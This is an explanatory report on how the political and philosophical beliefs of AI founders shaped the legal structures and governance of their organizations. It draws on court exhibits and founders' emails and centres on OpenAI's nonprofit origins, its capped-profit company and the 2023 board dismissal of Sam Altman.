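# How founders' political ideologies shaped the governance of AI organizations

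## The beliefs, the legal forms and how to tell whether one shaped the other

The governance of an AI organization is the set of rules that determines who appoints its leaders, who receives its profits and who can stop it. Most technology startups have similar rules. The founders sell shares to venture capital firms, which get seats on the board and preferred shares, a class of stock with extra rights (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). The board answers to the stockholders, and the investors often hold most of the votes, so they can replace the management or push for a sale.

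Several of the best-known AI developers do not fit this pattern. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared the legal forms of eight AI companies. Five were ordinary for-profit companies or parts of one: Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The other three had at some point made a public purpose part of their legal foundations. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave trustees without a financial stake the power to elect a growing share of its board. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, a month after its incorporation in 2023. It dropped that status in May 2024. Some other AI projects run as networks of token holders or as cooperatives.

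People with strong political beliefs founded many of these organizations. Those beliefs are the obvious explanation for how the organizations are governed, but three others are also plausible. Advanced AI costs billions of dollars, so funders can set terms. The law allows only a few organizational forms. Founders also tend to want control, whatever their politics.

### Four families of belief

In this report, "political ideology" broadly means a set of beliefs about who should hold power and property and what may limit them. This includes effective altruism, though its members may not call it political.

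Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of it treats catastrophic risk from AI as a top priority, and most fears a system more capable than people that pursues its own goals and disempowers or kills humanity. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write that thinkers with influence in the movement, such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, favour governance by experts over wider democratic deliberation. Their sample text for this outlook comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does not speak for effective altruists. The text calls on the world to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and people who found AI companies have not chosen to halt.

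Libertarians put individual liberty and property first and want limited state power. They typically fear that a government, or a company close to one, will end up controlling AI. They trust individuals, voluntary exchange and, in cryptocurrency circles, rules that software carries out automatically. Some people on the left also fear a single controller but are less enthusiastic about markets. The word "decentralist" covers both groups and refers to anyone who believes that no company, state or person should control AI.

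Accelerationists want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible under market competition. The current Silicon Valley version is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Its adherents fear stagnation and regulation, and they trust entrepreneurs. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as their sample and find that it presents "builders" as the agents of progress and regulators as obstacles. They also trace the outlook to Silicon Valley's libertarian ethos, so accelerationism overlaps with libertarianism. But accelerationists worry mainly that someone will slow the AI race, whereas decentralists may worry that one company will win it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, object less to the faith in technology than to the faith that markets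 will guide it well.

Socialists and supporters of cooperatives believe that workers, users, communities or the public should own and govern productive technology. They trust democratic bodies and fear that a few owners will collect the gains from AI and the power that comes with it while everyone else loses income and a say. O'Neill and colleagues, who call their position "post-growth" rather than socialist, propose turning the core AI labs into not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership. They also see a strong case for nationalising AI development or handing it to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They share effective altruists' concern about human extinction but differ in blaming an economy that runs on profit and growth.

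### The legal forms

The available legal forms differ in who appoints the board, who gets the money, and who can sue when the people in charge break the rules.

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who gets the money | Who can sue the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit | Usually the sitting directors | No private owner; it must serve the charitable purpose | Mainly the state attorney general |
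| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Over the mission, only shareholders above a minimum holding |
| Purpose trust | Trustees usually choose their successors | The stated purpose | An "enforcer" |
| Company with multi-class shares | Holders of the high-vote shares, usually founders | Every share with economic rights | Shareholders |
| Token network | Often no board; token holders vote | Depends on the network's rules | Unsettled |
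| Cooperative | Members, one vote each | Members and common reserves | Depends on national law |

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy it or demand a dividend. In the US, state attorneys general are the primary regulators of nonprofits, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Charities Regulation 101*. Most can take action against directors who violate their duties, and can even dissolve the organization. According to The ALI Adviser, this role comes from trust law. A charity serves the public at large, so there was generally no identifiable beneficiary to watch the trustees and complain to a court, and judges gave that job to the attorney general. A nonprofit can also appoint the board of a for-profit company. OpenAI uses this arrangement, called nonprofit control, which involves a public official in the affairs of what is otherwise a business.

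A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders, like an ordinary corporation, but also a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in its charter. A director's decision satisfies this duty if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors are therefore free to favour the mission, but they have almost as much freedom to favour profit.

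To sue over the balance, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A stock-market listing therefore lowers the minimum stake in a $100 billion company from $2 billion to $2 million. But the blogger jeanne-s (2026) points out that people with that much money in a company have strong reasons not to sue it for neglecting its mission. She also quotes a finding that there is no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to protect a company's mission.

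In an ordinary private trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust serves a goal instead of particular people. Delaware's statute (reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack) permits such a trust even if the goal is not charitable. The trust document can name a person to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with only a general public interest in the goal cannot ask the court to appoint an enforcer. A purpose trust can influence a company by holding shares that elect directors, as Anthropic's does. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, report that the company picked the first trustees, who then choose their successors, and that the company and large, long-standing groups of its shareholders may enforce the trust.

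Multi-class shares separate voting power from financial stake. Usually, founders keep shares with many votes each and the public buys shares with few or none. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. They show that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all new listings, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founder control of this kind is now close to normal in the industry, so finding it at an AI company is weak evidence of anyone's politics.

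A company can also combine these legal forms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes a public benefit corporation in which the trust elects a majority of the directors and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' share brings its holder any money.

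Token networks, or decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), are meant to operate without a company. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, records who holds the network's tokens, and the holders vote on proposals or back delegates who vote for them. In the United States, it has been hard to settle who is legally responsible for a DAO. Fortune (2024) reports that a US financial regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, held every token holder of Ooki DAO liable for the network's actions and served them notice through the help chat box on the network's website.

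A private investor who had lost money on tokens raised a similar question in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. The law firm Duane Morris notes that Lido had no formal corporate structure or central leadership. The defence argued that Lido was only software. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a legal commentary, reports the judge's reply that people ran it, including about 70 employees. The judge allowed the investor to proceed with the claim that Lido was a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts.

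Wyoming's legislature offered DAOs a new legal form in 2024, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association. *Wyoming Adopts New Legal Structure for DAOs* (2024) explains that such an association can sue and defend itself in court and that its members are not personally liable for what it does. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* states that profits must go to the common nonprofit purpose and that dividends are generally not allowed. Founders who wanted a network beyond the reach of any state therefore get this protection by accepting a form that a state wrote and that generally rules out ordinary shareholder returns.

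A cooperative belongs to the people who use it or work in it. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles* gives each member of a basic cooperative one vote, whatever the member has paid in, and allows limited returns on that capital, if any. The surplus can go into reserves, to members in proportion to their transactions with the cooperative, or to other activities that they approve. A June 2026 draft of its *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity* is slightly looser, saying that members "normally" have equal votes. Outside money may come in only on terms that keep the members in control. A venture investor's board seats and preferred shares seem hard to fit with those terms, and that obstacle would hold back a cooperative AI lab however sincere its founders were.

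### What belief might explain, and how to test it

Three outcomes matter here. Ownership and control means who holds the votes, who elects the board and who collects the profits. Openness means how much of its work an organization gives away, above all whether it releases open weights, which are trained model parameters that anyone can download and run. Safety commitments are promises to test models for dangerous abilities and act on the results. Companies often publish them as a safety framework.

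Founders' beliefs don't fully determine how their organizations are governed. If they did, effective altruists would hand control to disinterested trustees, make many safety promises and hesitate to release weights. Decentralists would give everything away and leave nobody in control. Accelerationists would run ordinary companies and promise little, and socialists would share both ownership and models with members or the public. Even when a founder's beliefs match a company's charter, the match can be a coincidence. Four checks help to tell whether one shaped the other.

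Timing is the easiest test to apply. A reason founders gave before choosing a structure counts for more than one that appeared afterwards, which may be a justification for a choice already made. Morley and colleagues describe the convictions of Anthropic's founders, but they were the company's outside counsel and wrote after designing the trust. Their account is good evidence of how the trust works but weaker evidence of why it exists.

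Another test is whether a principle requires the people who profess it to give up money or power. If it doesn't, it is hard to tell whether the principle is only for show. Sometimes the sacrifice is required only later. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, but by jeanne-s's account, the investment firm SoftBank threatened to cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed the cap, which it did. Founders can also give up money while keeping power. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic's special share lets each co-founder keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their stock. This arrangement fits a belief that careful people should steer AI, but it fits a wish to stay in charge equally well.

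One test of a governance structure is whether it holds in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Fan and Nguyen recount that he was back within days, after nearly 670 of some 700 employees threatened to leave. Such a collapse is evidence that the structure was weak, but not that its founders were insincere, because founders can believe in a charter that later fails. Survival also proves little if nobody with money at stake ever challenged the structure.

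The most informative check is whether founders with other beliefs, who needed similar sums at a similar time under similar law, chose differently. Sometimes they chose the same basic legal form, as Anthropic and xAI did in taking a benefit-corporation form despite having very different founders. The comparison can only be rough because there are few organizations, the Chinese companies work under different law, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which means Anthropic and OpenAI are not independent cases.

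All four checks rely on founders' public statements, but founders have other reasons to profess a noble mission. It helps them recruit researchers and reassure investors, and it can be useful in court. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI was still telling a court it was a "Nevada benefit corporation" from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025. It had given up that status a year before the last of those statements.

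Labels need the same care. Many founders reject the ones that journalists and critics give them, but a denial is weak evidence because a label can hurt a founder's standing with customers or politicians. Formal membership can't always be checked either. Oldenburg and Papyshev used one investor's manifesto to represent accelerationism partly because the movement has few formal organizations. The safest evidence is what founders have called themselves, followed by a label from a named source, reported with the founder's objection if there is one.

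## OpenAI's founders and the fear of one person controlling AGI

OpenAI's four leading founders were Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds young startups, and Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Brockman had been chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company, and Sutskever had been a researcher at Google. Their motives are unusually well documented because Musk later sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose. A judge dismissed the claims in 2026, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports, but by then the founders' private messages were public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines court exhibits with emails that OpenAI released. Both sides chose what to publish, so the record has gaps. Still, the founders wrote nearly all of these messages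 years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of motive than later testimony.

### The case for a charity

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", set up so that "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the staff earned startup-like pay. A month later he proposed a mission of creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He thought the safest future was one in which many people held the technology.

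From the start, the founders wanted many people to use AI but a handful to control it. Under Altman's plan, a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide what was good for the world when that was not obvious: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." In October, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman suggested that he and Musk be the first two members of a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

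The founders most feared control by Google, which had bought DeepMind, the leading AI lab of the time, headed by Demis Hassabis. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had suggested calling the new lab Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". That April he told an aide that they had created OpenAI so that AI's power would be "not controlled by any one company or person". Brockman drafted a similar answer for a journalist, saying that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

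Musk wrote the first known draft of the mission statement on December 8, 2015, and Altman revised it within about an hour. Musk described AI as an extension of individual human wills and wrote that, "in the spirit of liberty", its power should not be "overly concentrated". Altman wrote that AI should not be concentrated in the hands of the few. OpenAI (2015) softened the wording in its public announcement three days later, keeping the reference to the spirit of liberty but saying only that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It also argued that as a charity, with no duty to earn a return, it could build value for "everyone rather than shareholders".

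OpenAI turned this into rules in its legal papers. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its Delaware certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015. Under the certificate, OpenAI had no stock and did not exist for anyone's private gain. Its property was permanently dedicated to its charitable purposes, and if it closed, any remaining property would go to another charity or to a government. OpenAI would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It went further in its application for tax exemption, saying that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, as ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports.

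The bylaws let the sitting directors elect and remove directors. By August 2017 the form listed only three directors: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, an OpenAI executive. No one can gain control of a charity without shareholders by buying votes, but power can still be concentrated in a small board accountable only to itself.

The founders were also less sure that OpenAI should be a charity than later accounts suggest. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that they had adopted the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity and had thought a public charity the most effective vehicle for it. OpenAI wrote that letter ten years later, while seeking approval to restructure. The copy of the 2015 certificate in the California filing does not mention AGI, although The Verge attributes AGI wording to articles of the same date. The emails show that general AI was the aim from the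 start. In November 2015, Musk proposed a pure charity in one email and, in another, called an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit "probably better".

OpenAI's charitable purpose also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and insisted on promising $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, as DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman reported recruits joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. This appeal mattered because OpenAI at first offered salaries of $175,000, while one of its recruits had an offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

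### A shared fear without a shared doctrine

The emails contain almost no party politics, and none of the four founders claims a political label in them. The phrase "in the spirit of liberty" sounds libertarian, but the same writer also wanted a future "desired by the sum of humanity". Altman promised in his first message to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, which few libertarians would do. In notes of a September 2017 call, Sutskever suggested that the mission could be to minimise existential risk by building friendly AGI. That is close to the main AI concern of effective altruists, though he did not call himself one. Brockman and Sutskever once asked Altman how AGI connected to his "political goals", but did not say what those goals were.

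Like decentralists, the founders opposed a single controller, but decentralists also distrust control by a state. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's AI ambitions and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's work. Brockman answered with a three-step plan: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "government project" at an unspecified date. So at least one founder was prepared to see a state take over. The founders agreed that it would be dangerous for one person or company to own AGI, but not on who should have it instead.

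### The 2017 talks on a company

By the middle of 2017, OpenAI urgently needed more money. It was finding that most progress came from larger experiments, which need more computing power. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for operation over the next year. He guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. Donations were far below that amount. While OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, Musk gave it under $45 million and all other donors together gave a little over $90 million, according to OpenAI's own figures in Fortune (2024).

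Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure even earlier, for a different reason. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because its people lacked urgency. In July 2017 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but perhaps no longer was. They quarreled instead over who would control the new company.

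On August 28, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, summarised Brockman and Sutskever's position. They could accept Musk having near-full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough time, but they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and said they should go and start their own company. Around the same time, his money manager asked whether to keep withholding the usual $5 million quarterly donation, and Musk said yes.

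As talks continued, a draft ownership table from September gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders 11% each. The Verge's account of the exhibits attributes the table to Brockman and Sutskever, so two people who feared domination by one person were offering Musk a majority. Board votes mattered more than shares. On September 13 Musk proposed that his investment round appoint four directors and the other founders hold three seats, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. With 16, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he was comfortable with.

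A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as he liked. He may well have meant to let his share of the votes shrink, but the terms would not have required him to.

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk's money manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on September 15. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They warned Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, they wrote, but he had shown during the negotiation how much it mattered to him. They reminded him that they had founded OpenAI to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared one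 under Hassabis. They argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not pressed the issue of control earlier because they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They also wrote that they could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

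Musk replied within minutes that this was "the final straw". He said they could leave or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis passed on Altman's report that another donor, Holden Karnofsky, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a charity. The Verge describes Karnofsky as a leader in effective altruism. OpenAI stayed a charity for the time being, mainly because the founders could not agree on who would run a for-profit.

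OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds details that make Musk look worse. It reports that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and that, when asked about succession, he talked about his children controlling AGI. This is the account of one party to a lawsuit. The emails are already damaging to Musk, but they do not contain the remark about his children.

### Brockman's private notes

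Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal. The entry they used most dates from August 2017, when the founders were choosing between Musk's leadership and a for-profit of their own. In it, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given the $29 billion above his original $1 billion goal to OpenAI's charity.

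Sherwood News quotes a longer extract from the entry. Before the question about money, Brockman called this the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. The entry, written a month before the email on dictatorship, shows both worry about Musk's control and hope of a fortune. It is strong evidence of mixed motives because Brockman had no audience to impress in a private journal.

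In his notes of November 6, 2017, after a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman recorded the conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", his term for a public benefit corporation. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed it three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", referring to Musk, and that Musk's version of the story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He thought that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

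OpenAI published longer extracts to rebut Musk's reading. According to OpenAI, Musk was offering to keep supporting the nonprofit if Brockman and Sutskever took a pledge that gave him two more board seats and barred them from quitting for a set period or poaching staff. OpenAI says they never took it because they thought they might later want a company. That is a fair reading of the line about the lie, in which Brockman is deciding not to make a promise, but it fits the line about not having been honest less well. Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit had weakened too. In the notes from that day, he tells Brockman and Sutskever that if they will not be happy with a nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp".

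None of the three treated nonprofit status as a matter of principle. Brockman ranked a benefit corporation with "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second and leaving to start something else third. But he was unwilling to work under Musk at Tesla, where Musk now wanted to move the whole project.

### Musk's exit

In January 2018 the founders considered raising the money through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. According to OpenAI, Musk at first agreed to this as a way to raise $10 billion. Members of the safety team had many worries, and by the end of the month Musk had decided that OpenAI would lose its credibility if it went ahead.

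Musk then wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, argued that a charity could not match DeepMind, which had spent about $250 million in 2016 without counting computing power. If OpenAI fell behind and kept publishing, he argued, it would only be helping Google for free. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for research from car sales. Musk agreed that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

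The others refused, and Musk left the board on February 20, 2018. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He still feared Google but had abandoned the charity. He would control AI at Tesla, a listed company that, as Brockman and Sutskever had pointed out to him, had a duty to its shareholders. He later founded xAI as a competitor to OpenAI.

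### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. OpenAI's leaders had sent it to Musk for comment a week earlier, and he replied, "Sounds fine." The Charter opens with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would try to build AGI but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter then sets out four principles.

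In the "Broadly distributed benefits" section of its charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". This makes policy of the founders' fear that one person could control AGI, though "unduly" leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI also says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, and normally that person can sue if it is breached. Humanity can't sue, so in practice enforcement falls to the state attorneys general who oversee charities. In the same section, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

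On long-term safety, OpenAI commits to research on making AGI safe. It worries that the late stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Brockman had made a similar argument to Musk in January, writing that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies. The promise to help a rival is the boldest in the document, since it could require OpenAI to give up the chance to build AGI first. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified, and its founders saw the most likely one, DeepMind, as a possible dictatorship.

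The technical leadership clause requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". To do that, OpenAI has to spend as much as the leading AI organizations, and the founders had just found out that donors would not pay for it. Their fear of Google therefore became an argument for raising money the way Google's rivals do.

Under the principle of "cooperative orientation" in its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to working with other institutions and providing public goods. It was publishing most of its research at the time but expected safety and security concerns to reduce that in future. Sutskever had already told the other founders in 2016 that being less open would make sense as they got closer to AGI.

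The Charter names no person or body to enforce these principles and contains no penalty for breaking them. It gained legal weight only a year later, when OpenAI wrote it into contracts with its investors.

### The capped-profit company

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which outside investors provide money and a general partner manages the business. The nonprofit controlled the general partner. OpenAI (2019) announced the company on March 11, explaining that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. The draft Altman had sent to Musk stated more bluntly that OpenAI had not managed to raise enough as a nonprofit and had feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit "would mean giving up our mission".

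OpenAI capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they put in, which was 100 for the first round. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion.

| Returns on a $10 million investment before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit gets the excess |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
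| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

The cap has no effect until an investor's return reaches 100 times the investment. TechCrunch reported a worry that OpenAI might end up no different from other AI startups. Musk's money manager had reached a similar view of the terms that Altman circulated in August 2018, calling them a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". In March 2018 Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times, half the final figure. OpenAI justified the higher cap by the risk that its first investors were taking, and expected later caps to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and quotes Altman in 2021 as putting the cap in "single digits now". At nine times, a $10 million investment could return no more than $90 million.

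The cap on investors' returns makes most sense to someone who expects AGI. OpenAI predicted that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude" more value than it owed to investors and staff, in which case nearly all of that value would go to the charity. In the 2018 terms, it advised investors to think of their money as a donation, because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". For people who believed this, a hundredfold return was a small price for the capital. Skeptics could consider the cap irrelevant and invest anyway.

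The partnership had rules to limit power as well as money. Its first duty was to the Charter, and investors and employees signed agreements accepting this even if they lost their whole stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own a stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts. At the launch, the board had three members who worked for the company, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, and five who did not, including Karnofsky. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

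This structure was a serious attempt to keep any one person from controlling AGI. No investor could buy control, and outside directors outnumbered the three insiders on the board. But the directors were not accountable to any electorate, and the chief executive they were meant to supervise was also a director and led nearly all the staff. The board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

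### Principle and rivalry

The founders' fear of one person controlling AGI seems sincere, because Altman and Musk wrote about Google's lead months before OpenAI existed and before either had anything to defend in court. The founders seem to have been less committed to any particular legal remedy. Musk questioned the charity before the launch, and within two years all four were ready to add a company to it or replace it with one.

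The founders also made sacrifices for this belief. Musk gave about $38 million, according to KTVU, and received no shares. Altman told him in 2018 that he planned to take no equity so that he would be "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable other than AGI. Brockman and Sutskever made the most convincing sacrifice in the record when they rejected the terms of Musk, their largest donor, while they had no other source of comparable money. It was not purely a sacrifice, though, because Musk's terms would have left them as minority owners whom he could overrule, and the course they chose instead made Brockman a multibillionaire.

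The founders all feared one person controlling AGI, and they had the same technology and the same need for money, but they disagreed about how to structure OpenAI. Musk wanted a company that he controlled, at least at first. Brockman and Sutskever wanted guarantees that control would spread, and in their September email they even offered to make themselves "easily firable". Altman favoured the nonprofit, then was open to a benefit corporation, then designed a hybrid, and every governing body he proposed in 2015 included a place for him. Altman and Musk both trusted themselves, and each founder's proposal follows more closely from whom he trusted than from the fear they shared.

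Musk and Altman both still fear that one person could control AGI. In 2026 Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" about it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring (Euronews, 2026). Musk had used the same image against DeepMind more than ten years earlier. When Altman wrote this, he was running one of the companies most likely to end up controlling AGI, and Musk's lawsuit to remove him was about to go to trial.

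## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power

Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without investor approval. They used this power once, to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and agreed within five days to take him back. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley concluded that the movement had attacked a company it thought was moving too fast.

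### A board seat and $30 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder associated with effective altruism, pledged $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, one of the five people Altman had once proposed as governors of the technology. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He wanted to help govern OpenAI at what he considered a crucial early stage.

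Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, its real gain was the public backing of a leading safety funder. But OpenAI needed money more than outsiders knew. The grant equaled more than a fifth of everything donors gave OpenAI while it was purely a nonprofit.

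Karnofsky also had personal ties to OpenAI's staff. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, and that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed only four directors: Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board because boards keep their discussions confidential.

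Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined later in 2018. She was a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Helen Toner joined that year. She was a former Open Philanthropy analyst who worked at a Georgetown University research center that Open Philanthropy funded. Both women had links to effective altruism, but neither sat on the board as its representative.

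The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three outside directors left over the next few months, and the others could not agree on replacements. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority then required four votes instead of five.

### Five days in November 2023

Around noon on Friday, November 17, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was dismissing him. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had voted to do so. They wrote in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had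 only minutes' notice.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication with Altman, not because of malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. By then investors and senior staff were pressing for Altman's return.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

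On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. About 500 people had signed by the morning. Fan and Nguyen report nearly 670 signatures from some 700 employees, and the final count was more than 700 of about 770. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

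Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, though Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

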